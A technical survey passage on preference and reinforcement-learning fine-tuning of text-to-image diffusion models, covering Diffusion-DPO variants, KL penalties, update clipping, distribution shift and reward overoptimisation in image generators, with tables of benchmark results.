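With SDPO, the winner's error fell early in training and stayed low. The model also scored higher than plain Diffusion-DPO on 79% of prompts under HPSv2 and 66% under PickScore. The guarantee covers only small updates and depends on a well-chosen μ. For Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9, which cuts the loser's part to a tenth of the calculated limit. At that setting, the method is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners whenever the two gradients conflict strongly.

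*PrefPI* (2026) describes a different fix for the same problem. Its version of Diffusion-DPO stops training from indefinitely raising the model's error on the rejected image, and uses the model from each round as the reference for the next. These changes made repeated rounds of training much more stable.

### Pairs from the model's own trajectories

Diffusion-DPO must approximate the noisy images that led to a finished picture, because a different model may have generated it. D3PO, introduced by Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, avoids this approximation. The current model generates two or more images from the same starting noise, and every intermediate latent is saved. A person picks the better image, and training applies the DPO loss to each pair of denoising steps, whose probabilities are known exactly. Training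 on one step at a time also saves memory, since Yang and colleagues estimate that training on a whole trajectory at once would take more than 100 GB.

D3PO assumes that every denoising step that led to the preferred image was better than the matching step for the rejected one. If an image is preferred because it has the right number of people, but a later step gave one of them a sixth finger, training reinforces that step too.

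The derivation also has a gap, because its formula for the best policy leaves out the normalising constant. This constant depends on the current noisy image, so it cancels at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise, but generally not at later steps, where their images differ.

To test D3PO without human raters, Yang and colleagues used file size and an automatic aesthetic score as stand-ins for preferences. D3PO used only which image in each pair scored higher, yet did nearly as well as DDPO and other methods that used the actual scores. To improve prompt fidelity, they used human preferences in ten rounds of 4,000 prompts, with 16 people comparing two images for each prompt. Other raters then compared the results on 300 prompts and chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for reward weighting, 14.7% for the original model and 11.0% for fine-tuning on the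 preferred images. This is good evidence that direct human choices can train a generator, but it took about 40,000 comparisons of newly generated images. In these experiments, each round's model became the reference for the next, so the KL penalty didn't limit the total distance from the original model.

Step-aware methods don't assume that the preference between two final images applies to every denoising step. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two such methods. SPO trains a network to score noisy images, then compares candidates for the next step that branch from the same noisy image. Because the candidates share this starting point, the normalising constant cancels. LPO builds the scoring network from a diffusion model, which can already process noisy latents without decoding them into pixels.

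Both methods bring back a learned judge, which DPO was meant to remove. So does *PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which leaves the generator frozen and trains a small classifier on preference pairs with a DPO-style loss. During generation, the classifier's gradient nudges each noisy image towards a higher preference score. The target distribution is the frozen generator's distribution multiplied by the classifier's score, so the generator serves as the reference and the classifier as the reward, although Wang and colleagues say their method needs no reference model.

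### One like or dislike per image

Diffusion-KTO, from *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), uses images individually labelled, for example as liked or disliked, instead of pairs. Without a second image, log Z(c) does not cancel, so the method compares the image's implicit reward with a baseline. A utility function then converts the difference into a value to maximise, and its shape determines how much an already well-liked image still affects training.

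Services collect labels such as likes far more easily than comparisons. However, the published model that other researchers usually test was trained on Pick-a-Pic's pairwise choices, so its results don't show how well the method works on likes from a gallery site.

### Changing the divergence

Diffusion-DPO can also be seen as an attempt to match the generator to the ideal distribution. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with many samples from the reference model, the gradient of Diffusion-DPO matches that of a forward KL divergence. This divergence is large when the model rarely produces images that are likely under the ideal distribution, so a model that can't match the ideal exactly tends to spread its output over many kinds of image. The reverse KL divergence tends to concentrate the model on the most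 likely kind, because it is large when the model produces images that are unlikely under the ideal distribution.

Their method, DMPO, uses the reverse version. Writing u for the quantity inside σ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, the DMPO loss is

σ(u) · log(σ(u)/(1 − α)) + σ(−u) · log(σ(−u)/α)

The Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as u grows, but the DMPO loss reaches its minimum at u = log((1 − α)/α), which is about 4.6 for α = 0.01. At that point, the model implies a 99% chance that people prefer the winner, and increasing u further does not lower the loss.

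This limits the gap but doesn't stop the winner's error from rising. In the worked example, where both errors rose, u went from 0 to 3, and the DMPO loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.04. Fu and colleagues saw the winner's error drift upwards under DMPO as well.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model of points on a plane, whose preferred data came from two clusters in a 60:40 ratio. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples out, while DMPO concentrated them on the larger cluster. Li and colleagues present DMPO's result as more precise alignment, but if the clusters were two styles of picture, the model would lose the style that 40% of people prefer.

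On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO had the highest PickScore of the methods tested, at 21.65 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 21.06 for Diffusion-DPO and 20.66 for the original model. Its lead over Diffusion-DPO was smaller on newer models, at 22.64 against 22.56 on SDXL and 22.94 against 22.81 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore was trained on choices made by Pick-a-Pic users, which also supplied the training pairs.

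The human study compared DMPO's images with those from the original model and four other training methods on 100 prompts, giving 500 pairs and 1,500 judgements. People preferred DMPO's images to every alternative overall, for visual appeal and for fidelity to the prompt. The study covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DMPO's lead on automatic metrics was largest, so it doesn't show that people would notice a difference on newer models.

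No official code for DMPO was available, so Fu and colleagues wrote their own implementation and got weaker results. The table shows their scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 prompts, with PickScore and HPSv2 multiplied by 100.

| Training method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | 26.97 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred images | 21.68 | 28.38 | 5.79 | 0.66 |
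| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.64 | 27.66 | 5.63 | 0.56 |
| DMPO | 21.31 | 27.66 | 5.65 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 21.74 | 28.27 | 5.87 | 0.62 |
| DMPO with SDPO | 21.82 | 28.48 | 5.86 | 0.71 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images alone beat Diffusion-DPO on every measure, so much of the benefit on this old model seems to come from training on better images. On SDXL, the same fine-tuning lowered PickScore from 22.90 to 22.28, probably because many of the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are no better than what SDXL already produces. Diffusion-DPO left the score almost unchanged at 22.88, and adding SDPO raised it to 23.08. Rejected images therefore become more useful in training when the preferred images are no longer good enough to imitate.

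### Does dropping the reward model prevent overoptimisation?

Reward overoptimisation happens when training exploits the errors of a reward model. Preference losses don't use a reward model, so it seems that training has no such errors to exploit. Lamba and colleagues make the more modest claim that doing without a reward model avoids misspecifying one.

Training without a reward model does not remove errors that come from the people who supplied the preference labels, because a preference loss fits the same labels. If users tend to click on images with saturated colours, both a reward model and Diffusion-DPO will learn that tendency.

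The implicit reward is still a learned score, even though no separate network scores the images. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry loss to a finite set of preference pairs, just as they would fit a reward model. The pairs don't directly constrain the implicit reward of images unlike any in them. Yang and colleagues argue for removing the reward model, but they also argue that their method is equivalent to learning the best reward model and then training on it.

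Preference losses can make overfitting worse. Most pairs have a single label, so the loss is lowest when the model treats every choice as certain, including careless ones. Widening the gap between the preferred and rejected images always lowers the loss further, even though it moves the model further from the reference model. Identity preference optimisation, a variant from language-model research, adds regularisation to limit this.

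In Fu and colleagues' longer training runs with plain Diffusion-DPO, HPSv2 and PickScore rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. The gap in implicit reward grew while image quality declined, which fits the definition of reward overoptimisation, even though the training used no reward model.

Removing the reward model did not prevent the failure. Much of the damage probably came from the way the loss treats losing images, and not necessarily from errors in the preference labels, because SDPO's scores kept rising and then held steady on the same data.

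Offline Diffusion-DPO has an advantage over online training because it never searches for images that a reward model overrates. Developers lose this protection if they use PickScore to choose among saved versions of the model, because PickScore is itself a reward model and they are then selecting for its errors. They also give up a separate reward model, which, as Lamba and colleagues point out, can score images for new prompts and be reused over several rounds of training.

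### What developers have disclosed

Stability AI used Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026, mostly from Alibaba and ByteDance, describe training that relies more on rewards.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training an image model with both DPO and GRPO. Annotators picked the best and worst of several images for each prompt. For some prompts, they compared the images with a reference picture and rejected the worst one if it differed too much. The developers then applied a version of Diffusion-DPO that compares errors in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise. They used DPO for most of this training because it takes less computation and scales well, and followed it with a smaller round of GRPO.

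*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the successor's alignment stage, which uses several reward models and an adapted form of GRPO, but no DPO. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on pairwise choices and another on ratings from 1 to 5, then used each to train the generator. The generator trained with the ratings-based reward model produced better-looking images with fewer artefacts. They suggest that a rating records how good an image is, while a pair records only which image is better. Their evidence is a visual comparison of examples. Although it concerns reward models, the pairs used in DPO have the same limitation.

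With classifier-free guidance in both sampling and training, the images eventually collapsed. Without guidance, the model gradually lost its range of styles and its knowledge of the world. Using guidance only to generate the images for scoring avoided both problems. The team trained separate models for generation and editing, then trained a single model to reproduce the velocities of both. In public comparisons of text-to-image models, this model scored 78 rating points above the base model, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons against it.

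ByteDance's developers explored DPO and DDPO for *Seedream 2.0* (2025) but instead trained it with three reward models, for prompt fidelity, appearance and lettering. For the video model *Seedance 1.0* (2025), they report that maximising rewards directly worked better than DPO, PPO or GRPO. They alternated between training the generator and updating the reward models, and found that this raised the performance the generator could reach.

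*SeFi-Image* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT after pretraining. It tags each prompt with the skills being tested, such as layout or lettering, and scores the images on those skills, so an attractive picture that ignores the prompt is less likely to get a high reward. It discards prompts whose images all score about the same, and trains on the best and worst images from the remaining prompts.

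## Shift between training and use

Distribution shift is one name for three different mismatches:

- The images in a fixed preference dataset differ from the images that the current model makes.
- The prompts in training differ from the prompts that users write.
- The sampler that produces images for training differs from the one in the finished product, as with *Flow-GRPO*'s 10 steps in training and 40 in testing.

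Fixing one mismatch may not fix the others. Sampling new images from the current model keeps the training images up to date, but they still come from training prompts. The new images can also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which is one cause of reward overoptimisation.

### Fixed images and a changing model

As offline training changes a model, it starts to make images unlike any in the fixed dataset, which has no labels for them.

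In DPOK, Fan and colleagues compared offline and online training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 20,000 images for each version and scoring them with ImageReward. The offline version trained only on images from the original model, weighted by reward. The online version trained on new images generated by the latest model. Each run used a single prompt, such as "Four wolves in the park". Online training reached higher ImageReward scores, and eight raters preferred its images for both fidelity and quality. The offline models often produced oversaturated colours. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh images, because the two versions also used different update rules.

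In offline training, the KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference only on noisy versions of the original model's images. In online training, it compares them on images the current model is making, so it can respond to faults that appear during training. On a prompt for a green rabbit, online training without the penalty sometimes gave unnatural shapes and oversaturated colours, while training with it scored high on both ImageReward and aesthetics. Adding the penalty to offline training improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward.

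Because each denoising step is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the divergence between the two models at a step is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. For the noise schedule that Liu and colleagues use in *Flow-GRPO*, this simplifies to

KL at one step = (h/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v − v_ref‖²

where h is the step size, a is the noise setting, and v and v_ref are the velocities from the trained and reference models. With equal step sizes, the same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at t = 0.1, near the end of generation, as at t = 0.9. The penalty therefore restrains the early steps, which set the layout, much less than the late ones.

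DPOK also omits one term of the exact gradient to make training more efficient. The remaining terms bring the two models closer together on the noisy images that the current model reaches. The omitted term would also make the current model less likely to reach noisy images on which the two differ.

The penalty prevents different kinds of damage depending on the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained on text rendering, the automatic quality rating fell from 4.07 to 3.66 without the penalty, but only to 4.06 with it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 93% without the penalty and 92% with it. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, quality didn't fall, but the images converged on one style and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this collapse but made training take longer, and some prompts still showed reward hacking.

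Developers can also measure distance from the reference model with a divergence other than the usual KL. Sun, Xia and colleagues derived a preference loss for each of several alternatives in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*. (DMPO instead changed the divergence from the ideal distribution.) The choice affects how strongly the loss raises the winner's probability relative to how strongly it lowers the loser's. Suppose the winner is now 1.2 times as likely as under the reference model and the loser 0.8 times as likely. The upward push on the winner is then 0.67 times as strong as the downward push on the loser with the usual divergence, 0.55 times with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of both, and 0.44 times with the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

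On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Jensen–Shannon version had the best average on all four preference measures, and Sun and colleagues recommend it, but its lead was tiny. On ImageReward, it averaged 0.631 over 400 prompts, compared with 0.619 for the usual divergence, and each average has a standard error of about 0.05. With every divergence, a CLIP-based measure of similarity between generated images rose from 0.80 to about 0.84 or 0.85. These results are weak evidence that the choice of divergence matters much.

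### Limiting each update

Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch, not from the reference model. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does this badly. Clipping depends on the probability ratio ρ, which varies heavily with the random noise in each sampled step. If the true KL divergence between the new and old models at a step is D, log ρ has mean −D and variance 2D. With D = 0.02, about two thirds of the ratios fall between 0.80 and 1.20. One sample of a step can therefore be clipped while another sample of the same step is not, purely by chance.

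Flow-DPPO computes D exactly with almost no extra computation. It blocks an update only if D is above a threshold and the update would move the model still further from the old one. Blocking every update above the threshold made training collapse because it also blocked the corrections that would have brought the model back.

In *λ-Controlled GRPO*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) use a "path variance" λ, equal to twice D, to predict the average and spread of the ratios. They rescale the ratios accordingly and give less weight to any denoising step whose λ exceeds a budget. With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they compared this with an earlier method that normalises the observed ratios. Under the earlier method, late-step λ rose to 3.4 times the budget, and the score fell between training steps 40 and 80. Under the new method, λ stayed near the budget and the score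 kept improving. The new method scored higher than the earlier one on 61.3% of 762 held-out prompts.

The advantage was less consistent on FLUX.1-dev, where the method tied with plain Flow-GRPO on PickScore and the differences on GenEval were too small to rank the methods. These results come from single training runs.

Limiting each update doesn't limit the total change. Divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the distance a step's mean has moved, so 100 rounds that each move the mean by the same amount in the same direction produce 10,000 times the divergence of one round. Flow-DPPO's objective therefore includes a separate KL penalty for distance from the reference model.

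| Method | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | The age of the training images | Total change from the reference model |
| KL penalty at each step | Average change from the reference model on training prompts, through a charge and not a ceiling | Behaviour on other prompts |
| Ratio clipping | A noisy estimate of change since the model generated the batch | Change that builds up over many rounds |
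| Flow-DPPO's threshold | Further movement once the exact change since that point is too large | Change that builds up over many rounds |
| λ-controlled GRPO | The weight of steps that have changed a lot since that point | Change that builds up over many rounds |

### Prompts that training never used

None of these methods involves measuring anything on prompts outside the training set. The most detailed evidence on such prompts comes from *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026). They tested the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained with a KL penalty, on the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which was in its training set. For each prompt, they generated 32 images with the original model and 32 with the trained one, using the same 32 starting noises for both.

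The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k images is correct. An image counts as correct only if it has exactly the requested number of every object, whereas GenEval's own rule usually accepts extra objects. The scores are therefore lower than the published ones.

| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@32 | Original images needed to match one trained image |
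|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Two coloured objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

For the first four skills, the original model could already draw a correct image for nearly every prompt given enough attempts. Training made the model succeed more often but barely changed which prompts it could draw correctly, an effect Zhang and Liu call sharpening.

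Spatial relations improved in a different way, which Zhang and Liu call unlocking. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 relation prompts. The trained model got those prompts right 93% of the time, about as often as the other relation prompts. The main problem had been arranging the objects. When Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for each of the 31 prompts, the original model drew both objects in 28% of the images, but only 5% of the images with both objects had them in the right places. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Prompts about two coloured objects showed a mixture of sharpening and unlocking, as did a separate model trained on text rendering.

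The overall figure of 31 images is not representative of any individual skill, and the choice between training the model and selecting from its original images also depends on the skill. Using the same detector to pick the best of eight original images recovers 41% of the gain from training for relations and 90% for the other five skills.

Zhang and Liu explain the difference by how GRPO learns. Training on one prompt can only shift probability among the kinds of image in that prompt's group. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 24 images has no successes 79% of the time, and such a group contains no information about the correct arrangement. But all prompts share the same weights. If the original model fails on many relation prompts because words such as "left" have little effect on its layouts, successes on some prompts can correct the fault for the rest. Relation prompts made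 up 41% of the training samples, which provided plenty of data for this correction. The explanation fits the results, but Zhang and Liu didn't test directly whether updates from different prompts change the weights in the same direction.

The trained model's images were also less varied. The average distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Most of this drop remained when Zhang and Liu compared only correct images. A user who generates several pictures to choose from gets more correct ones, but the pictures are more alike.

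### What the KL penalty holds in place

Zhang and Liu also tested the version of Flow-GRPO trained without a KL penalty. Its average success rate was 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the version with the penalty. But the two versions' success rates differed by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts. The version without the penalty did better on 62 of these and worse on 55.

For the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, so every image fails. The version trained with the penalty also drew toys and failed all 32 times, while the version trained without it drew a bear that the detector accepted all 32 times. A toy is a reasonable reading of the prompt, although the official score makes the penalty look like a failure. When Zhang and Liu told the detector to look for a teddy bear, all the toy images they rescored passed.

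Removing the penalty also made the images worse in ways the detector's score doesn't measure. Every image had the same pale background, and different starting noises gave nearly the same composition. Some prompts also got lower detector scores. The original model drew "a white sandwich" correctly in 9 of 32 images, the version trained with the penalty in 27, and the version trained without it in 1. Ten prompts scored more than 0.1 below the original model when the penalty was removed, compared with one when it was kept.

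### Objects that training never used

New prompts can also contain new objects. Zhang and Liu trained their own models on prompts with 60 kinds of object and held out 20 other kinds. After 14,000 images covering all skills, success rose from 0.51 to 0.56 on unseen prompts from the official set, and from 0.46 to 0.53 on prompts about held-out objects. These small gains carried over to new objects, and they were sharpening.

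The ability to solve prompts that the original model had never solved carried over more slowly to new objects. A second model was trained only on spatial relations. After 78,000 images, its overall success rate had risen from 0.17 to 0.53 when both objects had appeared in training, and from 0.17 to 0.40 when neither had. The gap was wider on prompts that the original model had never solved, where the success rate was 0.45 for familiar objects and 0.14 for new ones. Training on another 17,000 images closed neither gap. If the model had trained on a prompt's objects, training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference.

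These were single runs with far less training than Flow-GRPO used. With a similar split of objects and full training, Liu and colleagues raised success on position prompts with unseen objects from 0.26 to 0.84, so more training probably closes much of the gap. Their model trained on all the objects scored 0.99 on the official position prompts, which suggests that some of the gap remains.

Results were also uneven on T2I-CompBench++, a more varied benchmark with objects and relations quite different from those in GenEval. Flow-GRPO's score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.37 to 0.45 for three-dimensional relations, but fell slightly for texture.

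The main way to reduce the mismatch between training and use is to choose better training prompts. They need to cover many objects and skills, resemble what users write, and include enough prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds for it to learn from. GenEval's short templates don't resemble most users' prompts. Users also write hostile prompts, and norms change over time.

### The sampler in training and in use

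Flow-GRPO uses 10 denoising steps in training and 40 when the trained model is used, but this change causes few problems. Zhang and Liu found that the trained model had the same success rate, 0.91, at 25 steps and at 40.

Few-step models are a harder case because the excess noise from Flow-GRPO's training sampler grows with the square of the step size. With the usual noise setting of 0.7 and evenly spaced steps, a step that starts at t = 0.75 leaves the noise variance about 0.3% too high in a 40-step run, 7% in a 10-step run and 73% in a four-step run. A four-step model trained this way would learn from much noisier images than it handles in use.

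A method called Flow-CPS avoids the excess. After each step, the image contains some of the noise that the network detected in the previous image and some fresh noise, and Flow-CPS keeps their combined variance at the correct level. Developers still have to choose the split by trial and error. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it instead. For a step from noise level t to s, their coefficient for the old noise is

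b = s²(1 − t) / (t(1 − s))

and the coefficient for fresh noise is √(s² − b²). For a step from 0.75 to 0.5, these are 0.17 and 0.47, so most of the noise is fresh. This split minimises the KL divergence that a given change in the network's velocity would cause, which makes the ratios less erratic. Larger steps remain more sensitive to such changes, so the method also gives them less weight.

Wu and colleagues trained four-step versions of the image model Qwen-Image and the video model Wan2.1 on the same four steps they use after training. This removes the mismatch in step count, but training still adds noise that the deterministic deployed sampler does not. Their method reached higher final rewards than Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS on both models, though higher rewards do not necessarily mean better images or videos.

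Another remedy is to train on finished images, as DiffusionNFT does, because developers can then collect images with the sampler they deploy. Wu and colleagues aligned models that were already few-step generators, so their results don't show whether alignment survives when a developer aligns a 40-step model and compresses it afterwards.

### Is closeness to the reference a good sign?

Developers can't test a model on every prompt that users might write. They can measure its distance from the reference model during training, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the model will be reliable on new prompts.

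Ping and colleagues provide the best evidence that it helps. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from GenEval 2 with several rewards at once, then measured PickScore on a separate set of prompts. The table includes GRPO-Guard, an earlier method that normalises the ratios, and gives the KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by 1,000.

| Training method | Training sampler | Distance from reference | GenEval 2 | PickScore on other prompts |
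|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 12.4 | 19.99 |
| Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO | 3.81 | 39.9 | 22.07 |
| GRPO-Guard | Flow-GRPO | 3.33 | 47.8 | 22.32 |
| Flow-DPPO | Flow-GRPO | 2.49 | 48.1 | 22.58 |
| Flow-CPS | Flow-CPS | 3.18 | 44.6 | 22.08 |
| Flow-DPPO | Flow-CPS | 2.52 | 51.6 | 22.51 |

Among models trained with the same sampler, those closer to the reference did better on the other prompts. This also held for a second base model, FLUX.2-klein, and is consistent with Zhang and Liu's finding that fewer prompts got worse when training included a KL penalty.

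The untrained model is the main counterexample, with a distance of zero and the lowest score in both of the last two columns. A model that stays close to the reference keeps its faults as well as its skills, and one that stayed very close would still fail most spatial prompts. The gains on those prompts required a large change in how the model arranges objects.

The distance is also an average over training prompts, so it can be small while the model gets much worse on a particular new prompt. It depends on the training sampler too. In Flow-GRPO's formula, lowering the noise setting from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies the divergence for the same change in velocity by 32, even though the deployed model is identical.

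By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two models' images for a prompt is 0.02, the shares of images with any given fault differ by at most 10 percentage points. But Wu and colleagues, following Flow-GRPO, divide the divergence by the number of values in the latent, which is 65,536 for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion 3. A reported value of 0.001 at one step is therefore about 66 before that division, which is too large for the inequality to put any limit on the difference in faults.

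Developers can reasonably use closeness to the reference model to choose between trained models that have similar rewards, the same starting point and the same sampler, but it is a poor measure of reliability, which they need to test on new prompts. Zhang and Liu recommend reporting two numbers for each skill: how many images from the original model it takes to match one from the trained model, and how many previously unsolved prompts the trained model now solves. They recommend reporting both numbers for objects that appeared in training and for objects that did not.

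## When the score rises and the images get worse

In reward overoptimisation, the reward rises while the images get worse. A test on new prompts may not detect this, because its reliability depends on the score it uses. If training has fitted the generator to that score's mistakes, the same mistakes may produce a high result on new prompts. *PAST* (2026), a paper on more efficient sampling, calls the problem unresolved.

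*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition from earlier work on reinforcement learning. A reward is hackable if some model that earns the highest possible average reward does worse than the reference model by the true standard. No real training run gets that far, so researchers usually look for the point where quality starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. Suppose people prefer the trained model's images to the reference model's 65% of the time halfway through training and 55% of the time at the end, while the reward rises throughout. The second half of the run was overoptimisation, even though the final model still beats the reference model.

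Several other changes can look similar:

- In an accepted trade-off, the developer knows that training will make one quality worse and considers the gain in another worth it. Plainer backgrounds may be a fair price for legible lettering on a road sign.
- With a noisy metric, the apparent decline disappears when the developer scores more images or repeats the test with different starting noise.
- Loss of variety is a property of a set of images. Ten nearly identical pictures can each be excellent.

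### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A reward model is reliable only on images similar to those it was trained on. But training a diffusion model against it favours whichever images score highest, and those scores come partly from real quality and partly from the reward model's errors.

A small calculation shows how this can reverse progress. Suppose each image's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. For the 99% of images that resemble the reward model's training data, quality averages 0, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. For the other 1%, which are unfamiliar, quality averages −2, and the error has a standard deviation of 3 because nobody tested the reward model on such images.

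Among images that score 3, about 1% are unfamiliar and average quality is about 1.5. Among those that score 6, about 60% are unfamiliar and average quality falls to 0.5. Nearly all images that score 8 are unfamiliar, and their average quality is about −1, worse than a typical image before training. Selecting moderately for a high score therefore improves the images, but selecting too strongly makes them worse.

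Rewards based on rules fail in a simpler way, because they measure only part of what people want.

### One generator, several rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on different rewards and compared the results. The generator, Janus-Pro, is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model, so it produces an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text. The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preferences; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and the detector together. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

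Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the scores for objects and prompt fidelity. The images had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The detector and ORM raised scores for prompt fidelity but lowered those for appeal and image quality, and the pictures became simple scenes built around one or two objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

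All four runs also produced malformed structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, but people had judged only one to contain such artefacts. The table shows which image each judge scored higher. For accuracy, a tie counts as half right.

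| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector and HPS have low scores for different reasons. The detector usually gave both images the same score, so training on it does not discourage artefacts. When its scores differed, it scored the clean image higher in 46 of 59 pairs. HPS almost never gives ties, but it scored the flawed image higher nearly half the time, so training on it can reinforce artefacts.

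ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own addition, prompts an existing vision-language model to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrites the question using the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. The 80% figure would be too optimistic if those images overlap with the test pairs.

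Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made images more realistic in every setting, according to GPT-4o. When it was added to HPS for the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model, the realism score rose from 0.47 to 0.66, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Hong and colleagues consider that a reasonable trade-off because part of the lost aesthetic score had come from exaggerated colour.

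In the same benchmark, the damage varied with model size. With every reward, the 1-billion-parameter version produced more realistic images than before training, despite the artefacts. Training the larger version on HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly reduced consistency with the prompt. Only the larger model therefore met the strict definition, which requires a model to end up worse overall than it started. Training it on HPS and the detector together raised all three of GPT-4o's ratings, so combining the two rewards helped more than the example images suggest.

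### The same failures in diffusion models

Diffusion and flow-matching models show most of these patterns. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 using their gradient-based method, DRaFT. The images became more colourful and less photographic, and the model added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the reward favoured larger image files, training eventually produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

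He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a GenEval detector reward without a KL penalty. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while the HPSv3 score, which they did not use in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. The images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes simplified compositions and missing backgrounds after training on GenEval alone, similar to Janus-Pro's object-centred scenes.

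The match is good for colour and simplification. It is weaker for malformed structure, because nobody has repeated the 202-pair test with images from diffusion models.

### Stopping early or shrinking the change

The simplest remedy is to save the model at intervals and keep a version from before the images got worse. This takes almost no extra computation, but someone has to look at the images, or trust another score, to find the right version.

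LoRA scaling starts from the final model instead. LoRA training keeps the original weights W fixed and learns a small addition, ΔW. The developer then generates images with W + s · ΔW, where s ranges from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully trained model). Clark and colleagues used s = 0.75 for a model trained on three rewards at once.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a reason this might work. If the training loss is bowl-shaped around the trained weights, scaling the change in weights by s gives the same result as training with a penalty on that change. For a penalty of strength a, s equals 1/(1 + a), so 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of one third. The real loss is bowl-shaped only close to the trained weights, so the argument is less reliable for small s.

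Clark and colleagues trained models on HPSv2 and checked them with PickScore. LoRA scaling kept more of the PickScore gain for a given HPSv2 score than early stopping or a KL penalty did. Their KL penalty was a weak version, though, because they computed it only at the last denoising step, and that step has little effect on layout. Jena and colleagues compared the methods on the balance between reward and variety. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on models trained with PickScore, but the KL penalty tended to do better on models trained with HPSv2.

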